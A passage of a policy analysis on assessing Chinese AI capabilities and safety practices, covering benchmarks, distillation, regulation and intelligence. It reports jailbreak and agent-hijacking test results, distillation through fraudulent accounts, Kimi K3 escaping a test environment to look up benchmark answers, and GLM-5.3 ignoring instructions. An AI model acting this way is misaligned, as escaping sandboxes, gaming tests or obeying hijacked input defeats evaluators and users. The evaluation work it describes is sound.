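V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but only about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old, on those CAISI chose. Both organizations had an interest in the result. DeepSeek wants customers, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said "American AI dominates" in response to an earlier evaluation, according to NIST, which houses CAISI. CAISI's estimate still deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

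That earlier evaluation, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* says the American models' lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, and that DeepSeek's models cost more to use. In 2026, however, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Between these evaluations, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it better than earlier open-weight models but behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks.

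CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot launched the model. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

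In a second test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was for a model to run code of its own choosing. K3 never managed this, while the best US models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The testers had turned off the US models' safeguards, so these figures compare what the models can do. Customers of the US models would get more refusals.

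Governments don't always publish what they learn as fast as they did with K3. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. CAISI had the model and the results, so more trade with China wouldn't have helped the public learn about R1 sooner.

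### What CrowdStrike found by running DeepSeek-R1

A local copy also lets researchers look for behavior that the developer hasn't mentioned. In November 2025 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike published tests of whether political topics affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. CrowdStrike asked the model for ordinary programs and added details that should have made no difference to the code, such as the customer's location or religion.

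Without such details, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. When the prompt specified an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused about 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of those cases, it planned a full answer in its reasoning before refusing.

Because CrowdStrike ran the raw model, it could rule out filters on DeepSeek's website as the cause. A local copy also made it practical to repeat the requests many times without DeepSeek noticing or blocking them. An ordinary user would hardly notice eight extra flawed programs in a hundred. A tester needs roughly 400 programs of each kind to reliably tell a 19% rate of flawed programs from a 27% rate.

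CrowdStrike suggested that this behavior might be a side effect of training R1 to follow the Chinese government's political line. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage anyone. The published weights can't settle the question because researchers can use them to find out what a model does, but not why its developer trained it that way.

### What test scores leave out

Public tests don't cover models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment from spring 2026, put the gap at under two months for released models but about six months when unreleased models are counted, because Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model internally in February. The comment assumes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within a couple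 of weeks of finishing it. If Chinese developers also hold models back, the true gap should be smaller than the six-month estimate.

Scores can also be too high because a developer has trained its model on material that resembles the test. V4's results are consistent with this, since it beat Opus 4.6 on competition mathematics but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the two benchmarks that aren't public. But V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which come from a university's training platform, so part of the gap is probably a real weakness at long practical tasks. Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot released 35 benchmark results with K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Tests of mathematics and hacking run by outsiders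 put K3 much further behind.

A test score also doesn't show how much compute the developer used. The usual rule of thumb estimates training compute from the number of active parameters and the amount of training text, but open weights reveal only the number of parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), the training took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and 40 trillion tokens would have taken twice as many. The weights also don't show how much compute went into later trial-and-error training or failed experiments. A forecaster who sees a good Chinese model therefore can't tell whether the developer had more chips than expected or used them better.

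### Distillation and independent ability

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes it harder to infer from a test score what a Chinese developer could do alone. Suppose a company asks an American model a million difficult programming questions and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting model can program better, and a government worried about hackers should take its score at face value. But the company may not know how to reach that level without an American model to copy, and its progress may stall if it loses access.

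Distillation can improve a model's reasoning with relatively few answers from another model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its R1 model, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta to reason well. Those examples contain far less text than the trillions of tokens used in a model's initial training, which distillation on this scale doesn't replace.

The argument sharpened in the fall of 2026, after Chinese developers had gone about three months without releasing a new flagship following K3's success in July. 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that this gap followed tighter American defenses against distillation, and that many people therefore took it as proof that Chinese models had depended on copying. Moonshot had answered such charges by saying that K3 improved because of the company's own changes to the model's architecture. 佘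 regards K3.1 Pro, which was released after the defenses were tightened, as the most direct counterexample.

The lag partly supports 佘. If distillation were the main cause of China's progress, effective defenses should have lengthened the lag, but K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and K3.1 Pro was only 64. However, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it inherits anything K3 learned by distillation. Moonshot could also have saved American models' answers before the defenses were in place, or got around the defenses. A flagship that Moonshot trains from scratch in 2027 would be a better test, if the American companies can tell whether their defenses are working.

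### What American developers see in their account records

American developers have information about distillation that outsiders can't get from the finished models, because a company that sells access to a model can record who used it, what they asked and when. Bloomberg reported that in the fall of 2024, months before R1 surprised investors, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

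Anthropic gave the most detailed public account in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
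| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, and operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples are the benchmark, Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough exchanges to matter, while DeepSeek's own total looks small. The number of exchanges is only a rough guide, because a model can learn more from a long coding session than from a short answer.

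The records were also timely. Anthropic said it had detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An investor or a satellite analyst would have struggled to learn in advance which skills MiniMax was working on.

Outsiders can't check the attribution because the account data are private. Anthropic already supported export controls and used the disclosure to argue for them, so it had a reason to emphasize the scale. Still, it named the companies and gave separate totals, which makes the account more useful than a general accusation. 佘 covers further disclosures in the fall of 2026, including a warning from three US security agencies, new accusations by Anthropic and OpenAI's first public report on its measures against distillation.

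By then, Chinese companies were mostly not supposed to be customers. OpenAI began blocking access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere from using its services if they are more than half owned by companies from China or other unsupported regions. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

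With the ban, Anthropic gave up usage records from customers who used their own names. A year of records from a Chinese internet company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, might have shown which tasks it gave to Claude and which it moved to a Chinese model, which would be useful evidence of how good the Chinese model was in practice. Law-abiding customers of this kind have presumably left. The developers most determined to copy Claude kept using it through resellers, so Anthropic could still observe them, but less reliably. It found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

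The bans may still have been worth the loss. A company that leaves such accounts open in order to watch them also helps train its competitors' models, and forecasters would learn only what the company chose to publish.

### If the leading models stay closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights. According to Bloomberg, the company claims the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while releasing the weights of smaller ones. Raschka's figure of 93 days covers only open-weight models, so if Qwen4-Max is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the figure overstates China's lag.

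Outsiders can still score a closed model if the developer sells access to it. On April 20, 2026, Alibaba released a preview of the closed Qwen 3.6 Max, and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's range of likely scores was 12 points wide for Qwen and 11 for Kimi, so its estimate for the closed model was almost as precise as its estimate for the open one.

Closed weights limit other kinds of information more. Epoch AI labels its estimate of the closed Qwen3-Max's training compute "speculative", but labels its estimates for several of DeepSeek's open-weight models "confident". Researchers can't repeat CrowdStrike's experiment properly on Qwen4-Max, because they can't separate the model from any filters that Alibaba runs around it. Alibaba can also change the model between tests.

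Testers would have to send their questions to Alibaba as well. CAISI's PortBench is useful because developers haven't seen it, and running it on Alibaba's servers would give the company the tasks. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error than for other models.

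If a Chinese model's weights were closed, only paying customers could test it, so knowledge of Chinese capabilities would depend on trade. Chinese officials have already discussed limiting foreign use of the country's most advanced models, and the US government could forbid Americans to buy access. Outsiders who lost access would have to rely on Chinese users' reports, the developers' own benchmark results and whatever older or smaller models the companies still published.

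## What can be known of Chinese safety practices

Anyone with a copy of a Chinese model can test its refusals and its resistance to misuse, including whether it will help a hacker, but the copy doesn't show whether the developer ran such tests before releasing it. Outsiders depend on companies to publish safety frameworks and test results, and on Chinese regulators to say who has followed the rules. They learn almost nothing about testing before release, how companies protect model weights from theft, or what companies do with unreleased models.

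### Testing the safeguards of released models

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and can also run separate filters that block those requests or the model's answers. Testers send dangerous requests to see which get through, often using a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past the safeguards.

DeepSeek's models did poorly in early safety tests. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than those built on leading American models.

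Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better the following summer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. But when the request wasn't openly malicious, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. UK AISI and CAISI found the same weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network.

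GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored those answers for detail, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much they would help someone make a weapon.

The comparison with American models isn't quite like for like, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its online service, while the American models had their usual filters on. This is a fair way to find out what a hacker can get from a downloaded model, but it gives little evidence of how well Z.ai protects its own service. Even the refusals that Z.ai trained into the model offer limited protection, because users can remove them by altering the weights. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall treats the spread of Chinese open-weight models as evidence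 that safeguards under the developer's control have limits.

In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Two months later, the security research firm Irregular reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate simulations, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

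In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. CrowdStrike's experiment with DeepSeek-R1 supports this. The model's code had more security flaws when the prompt mentioned Tibet, and a tester who hadn't thought to mention Tibet would not have noticed the difference.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removed hacking data

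Moonshot AI explained one safety decision in unusual detail when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the further training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro made the model better at hacking as well as programming.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the hacking ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

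It then measured the effect with a test of its own, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, which happen to match whole numbers of tasks out of 21:

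| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test had 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The test may have had 42 or 63 tasks, which would also fit. But if it had 21, the model solved only two fewer tasks with the data removed, which could easily be chance. The improvement over Kimi K3 is much too large to be chance. On these figures, Moonshot's extra training raised the hacking score by 57 percentage points, and removing the data lowered it by fewer than 10.

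Outsiders can check some of this. Now that the weights are public, a tester with enough hardware can run K3.1 Pro on public hacking tests. Kimi K3's 32% score on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's V8 software, provides a baseline. Testers can also check Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. They could also train the weights on hacking material to see how quickly the lost ability returns. If it returns after a few days of cheap training, removing it offers little protection against a capable attacker.

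Outsiders can't check how much difference the removal made without either the version that scored 90.5%, which Moonshot has not released, or the training data. Moonshot's test is also internal, so they can't repeat it on the released model.

Moonshot's reasons are also hard to verify. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that about a week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have begun this training before the proposal was published, but it may have known that rules were coming. Its account is still valuable because few developers anywhere publish a comparison of a model with and without a safety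 measure.

### What Chinese companies publish about safety

Most Chinese releases come with much less information. SemiAnalysis found safety test results for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results by launch day.

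The 857 models must include many minor versions, since nine companies can't have released that many flagship models in under six years. Separate safety tests matter less for minor versions, and the companies could also have run tests without publishing them. But results are missing for important models too. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, it published no results for safeguards, hijacking or hacking ability.

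Chinese developers have made safety promises that are hard to verify without such results. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through a government-backed industry alliance, promising among other things to test their models for dangers before release. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed an international pledge at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 that called for a published safety framework by February 2025, but the company missed that deadline.

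The best-known attempt to grade developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public information and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. Neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral.

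In the previous edition, from December 2025, Z.ai scored 1.12 out of 4, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98. Anthropic led with 2.67, but the Chinese companies scored close to the weaker American ones, xAI (1.17) and Meta (1.10). Because the index relies on disclosure, a company that tests carefully but discloses nothing can get the same low grade as one that hardly tests.

Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, follows Chinese developers closely. In July 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework that proposed thresholds at which a developer should add protections or stop. That November, Concordia reported on tests of 50 models from 15 Chinese, American and European companies. The tests covered hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Testing all the models in the same way makes them easier to compare.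 But Concordia works in China and needs good relations with the developers and officials there, so it may be reluctant to criticize them.

Chinese companies became somewhat more forthcoming in the second half of 2026. In August, Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety as a reason. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

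*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's data removal support this, though two companies are a small sample. Both decisions also concerned hacking, the danger foreign governments were most visibly testing for.

### Registration, standards and labels

Chinese law requires more safety paperwork than American law does, but outsiders see little of it. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. It publishes the name of each service and company, but not the assessments.

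A technical standard from February 2024 shows what companies have to test. It lists 31 risks, most of them involving political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or violations of other people's rights. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

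A registered model has therefore probably passed a serious test of whether it censors political content. Registration is much weaker evidence that the model would refuse to help someone build a biological weapon. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public in China, including some of the models that forecasters most want to know about.

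Outsiders can check compliance with China's labeling rules more directly. Since September 2025, services have had to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. A researcher can generate an image in a Chinese app and look for both. This shows whether the company follows rules against deceiving the public, but not what other safety work it does.

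Beijing may soon require more testing of open-weight models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought the rules for these models might soon change. The draft export controls on hacking tools followed in October. If regulators decide that publishing weights counts as an export, developers may have to test hacking ability before every open release. Foreigners would benefit from those tests only if the results became public.

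### Tests and models that stay inside the company

A developer's most important safety decisions often leave no public trace. If a company releases a model that failed a test, only its employees may know. Outsiders can't see how well a company guards its unreleased models, or whether it lets them write code and run experiments without supervision.

Two American companies began giving outside evaluators more access in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI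 can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

METR's early findings show why such access is useful. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. No one could have learned this by testing released models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

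No Chinese developer is publicly known to have admitted independent assessors on similar terms. Chinese officials examine models before registration. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, mainly to see how the models answered politically sensitive questions. These officials may know a good deal about the companies' safeguards, but they don't publish their findings.

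An American assessor seems unlikely to gain access to a Chinese laboratory soon. The developer would worry about leaks to competitors, and Beijing would worry about leaks to Washington. American companies have trouble agreeing on much smaller steps. *AISN #82*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A Chinese assessor such as Concordia AI would be more realistic, and its findings would help foreigners if it could publish them without the developer's approval.

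### Whether business ties revealed safety practices

Outsiders learned almost nothing about Chinese safety practices from chip sales. Even the passages that John Moolenaar quoted from records of Nvidia's work with DeepSeek don't describe how DeepSeek tested whether its models were dangerous.

Corporate customers have more reason than a chip supplier to ask about safety. A bank that buys an AI service can demand test results or a security audit before it signs, and can complain when the model fails. But a company that downloads open weights usually has no contract with the developer, so it lacks this leverage. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. American companies may have learned a lot about how these models fail, but nobody systematically collects what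 they know.

A Western company can learn about the safety of a Chinese model without making its findings public. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers in January 2025, it said it had put the model through extensive safety tests. That May its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the company had altered the model to remove harmful side effects, but he did not explain what they were. Microsoft could do this work on the downloaded weights, so it didn't need a close relationship with DeepSeek.

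A customer who pays for access to a Chinese company's own service can learn things that the weights don't reveal. The customer can test the developer's filters, and can start testing the model before its weights are released.

Scientific exchange has had at least one clear success. When DeepSeek revised its R1 paper for Nature, it added information about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. DeepSeek wanted to publish in a leading foreign journal enough to answer questions it had not answered at launch. Joint research might produce more such disclosures if the companies' own engineers took part.

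### US–China talks on AI safety

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement gave neither side a way to inspect the other's systems.

AI returned to the agenda in September 2026, when Xi made a three-day visit to the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks described the two countries as beginning a dialogue on AI. American officials could learn from the talks which dangers Beijing takes seriously and which ministry is responsible for them. They would learn more if the two sides also compared test methods or agreed to report serious accidents. A Chinese official's description of a company's safety work would still need checking, especially if the official had never seen the company's internal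 tests.

Unofficial meetings have lasted longer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run discussions on AI and national security since 2019. Since October 2023, leading Western and Chinese scientists have also met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including in Beijing and Shanghai. Participants can speak more freely than diplomats, and foreigners can learn which risks Chinese scientists worry about. But many participants are academics or former officials, who may know little about a company's current training runs. Beijing's travel approvals could make it harder for the engineers who do know to attend, except when meetings are held inside China.

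## What intelligence agencies add

Intelligence agencies can try to learn things that no outside tester could, such as what a Chinese company plans to do with a model it hasn't released. But some of their information comes from ordinary business with China, so they too lose sources when trade stops. Nobody outside government can judge how much they still know, because their information is secret.

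### How business ties feed secret intelligence

The simplest method is to ask people who have been there. Since the late 1940s, staff at CIA offices in American cities have interviewed executives, engineers and academics returning from abroad. For part of the Cold War, this program was called the Domestic Contact Service. The interviewers say they work for the CIA, and travelers are free to refuse. Anthony Czajkowski, a CIA officer, described the technique in the agency's journal in 1959.

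American companies did little business in the Soviet Union, so few of these travelers had worked in a Soviet factory, and many had seen only what their hosts wanted them to see. Their reports were most useful to analysts who could combine them with other clues. In 1958, for example, a CIA analyst who knew the electricity industry found a photograph of a control room in a Soviet magazine. The photograph helped the agency work out how much power was reaching nuclear plants in the Urals, much as analysts now use a data center's power supply to estimate how many chips it has.

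Trade with China has given intelligence agencies good witnesses to Chinese AI development. An American engineer who has spent a week speeding up a Chinese company's training run could tell a CIA interviewer how many chips the run used and how often they failed. There is no public record of how many such interviews the CIA has held about Chinese AI, but the number of possible witnesses has certainly fallen as American companies have closed laboratories in China and withdrawn staff from chip factories there.

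The practice also gives Beijing a reason to distrust business travelers. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage. A traveler who only answers questions at home takes a smaller risk than a spy, but may still fear that a Chinese court would not distinguish between them.

License applications provide information without requiring anyone to travel. BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments on many of them, and the law withholds them from the public but not from other parts of the government. An intelligence agency can compare the buyer and address on an application for 10,000 chips with satellite images and intercepted messages.

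Governments can also ask companies for reports. During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers around the world about their production, inventories and customers. TSMC replied but said it had not disclosed data on specific customers, which anyone looking for Huawei's front companies would have wanted.

### What agencies can collect without trade

An employee of a Chinese laboratory could reveal a failed training run or the test results of an unreleased model. The CIA openly looks for such people, and in May 2025 it published videos in Mandarin encouraging Chinese officials to contact it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will still matter as AI changes intelligence work. But such sources are hard to recruit and protect in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or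 imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012.

Agencies can also break into a company's computers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, showed that the National Security Agency had entered Huawei's servers and copied emails and source code. The agency didn't need a commercial relationship with Huawei to do this. But the documents became public in 2014, and Huawei has had more than a decade to improve its security, so they don't show what the agency can read today.

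Government satellites take sharper pictures than commercial ones. In 2019 President Trump posted an image of an Iranian launch site in which, according to outside analysts, each pixel covered about 10 centimeters. The best commercial images have pixels of about 30 centimeters, so the government's image would have about nine times as many pixels for the same roof. That would help an analyst identify cooling units, but it would not show the chips inside the building.

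Computers can speed up the search. *Congress to the intel community* (Merchant, 2023) describes a 2017 test in which a computer and a human team each found 90% of a set of Chinese missile sites in commercial images. The computer took 42 minutes, and the team took 56 hours.

Aerial surveillance has filled gaps in American intelligence before. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Spy vs. AI* describes how the United States developed the U-2 spy plane because it knew too little about the Soviet Union, and later used it to photograph missile sites in Cuba. Large AI projects are hard to hide completely. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think countries can probably see a good deal of each other's projects as long as training the best models takes many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

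An agency that obtains a few chips might even estimate how many exist. During the Second World War, Allied economists estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured tanks. If the numbers run in order from 1, and the highest of *k* captured numbers is *m*, the estimate is:

*total = m + m ÷ k − 1*

The Allies used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate that Germany made 246 tanks a month from June 1940 to September 1942. Conventional intelligence had suggested about 1,400, and German records later showed 245. An agency could estimate Huawei's production of Ascend chips the same way. If it had ten chips and the highest serial number was 600,000, it would estimate that Huawei had made about 660,000. Huawei could defeat the method by numbering its chips in random order.

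### Why DeepSeek-R1 surprised Washington

DeepSeek's release of R1 on January 20, 2025, is the best public test of how well American agencies were following Chinese AI. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said they were "caught off guard", according to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025). The intelligence scholar Amy Zegart says in a Hoover Institution interview (Economy and Zegart, 2025) that R1 surprised the CIA but not Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years.

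Warner's account deserves more weight than Zegart's because he receives classified briefings. But he has long wanted the agencies to do more. In 2021 he told them they had been "a little bit asleep at the switch" about China's technological rise, according to Roll Call's *Senators press spy agencies to focus on China’s technological advances* (2021). Newsio's *‘Terrifying’* (2025) reports that he thinks the United States had seriously expanded spying on AI and chips only in the previous two to three years. If so, the effort was at most about two years old when R1 came out.

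Officials had received one fairly accurate warning. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with national security agencies, described it at a conference in June 2025. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, the company told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 appeared five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). Mulligan said OpenAI's mistake was not expecting a Chinese laboratory to catch up first.

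There had been a public sign of that too. OpenAI released its reasoning model on September 12, 2024, and only 69 days later, on November 20, DeepSeek released a preview of R1 that anyone could try. This was two months before the full model caused alarm.

Much of what officials needed was public, though some of it wasn't:

| What officials needed to know | Was it public before R1 came out? |
|---|---|
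| DeepSeek was a serious developer | Yes. Chinese media had profiled it since 2023, and SemiAnalysis had written about it |
| It could build a reasoning model | Yes, from the November preview |
| It could train a strong model cheaply | Largely. The V3 report gave the cost of the final training run in December |
| How many chips it owned | No. Outsiders had only estimates |
| How good the full R1 would be, and when it would come out | No. An agency would have needed a source or an intercept |

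The surprise therefore came mainly from failing to read, or to believe, what was already available. Fist (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* and blames a lack of technical expertise in government. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* points out that people who read such papers for a living were also surprised, and suggests they had assumed the American lead was insurmountable. Hiring more technical staff would help get the papers read, but those staff might share that assumption.

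The right clues are also easier to pick out afterwards. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* suggests that analysts could have started with Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, because the city offers AI developers up to $34.2 million a year in computing vouchers. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent only about 2,000 chips for a year, for all qualifying developers to share. An analyst who watched every Chinese city and start-up with similar promise would have raised many false alarms.

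The Hoover study of DeepSeek's researchers, which Zegart worked on, shows how much a small team could have learned. After R1 came out, a research assistant used AI tools to search the internet for the 223 people credited in DeepSeek's five papers, and found good information on 201. An agency could have done the same search after DeepSeek's earlier papers, then looked for and interviewed American colleagues of the researchers who had spent time in the United States.

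Even after the release, officials took time to form a view. Budd (2025) cites news reports that by late January the White House was evaluating DeepSeek's national security implications and Pentagon staff had used its chatbot for days before it was blocked. On January 29, Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quoted Warner asking, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" Fist told Congress that Washington first reacted based entirely on DeepSeek's account of its own model. If so, the results of the tests that CAISI reportedly ran in R1's first week had not reached the people who needed them.

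The agencies may have known more than these accounts suggest. The Cipher Brief notes that some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as fall 2024. An analyst may have written a good warning that no senior official read. The public record shows that policymakers were surprised, but it doesn't include the classified files.

More trade probably wouldn't have prevented the surprise. A well-placed business contact might have known the release date or the number of chips, but officials who had discounted the November preview might have discounted that information too.

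### The early reports on COVID-19

Open sources were also more useful than secret ones in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee reviewed classified reports from December 2019 and January 2020. Merchant writes that they found the most useful early warnings in public reporting, diplomatic cables and analysis by medical experts. The Democrats saw "little indication" that the agencies' most advanced collection methods had produced information useful to policymakers.

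In both cases, people in China had published important evidence, and specialists understood it before most officials did. Merchant also writes that officers on classified networks often can't easily reach the ordinary internet, an obstacle that would affect either subject.

The comparison is limited because many hospitals and patients notice an outbreak, while only a few hundred employees may know about an unreleased model. Open sources showed that DeepSeek was catching up, but they would be much worse at revealing a model that its developer meant to hide. Diplomatic cables aren't really open sources either, since they depend on officials in the country who can talk to people. The review also covers only two months and comes from one party.

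Secret intelligence has had clear successes, such as the Biden administration's correct warning that Russia intended to invade Ukraine. Commercial satellites could show troops near the border, but officials needed other evidence of what President Putin had decided to do with them. Similarly, an agency watching a new Chinese data center needs other evidence of what it will be used for.

### What the agencies publish about Chinese AI

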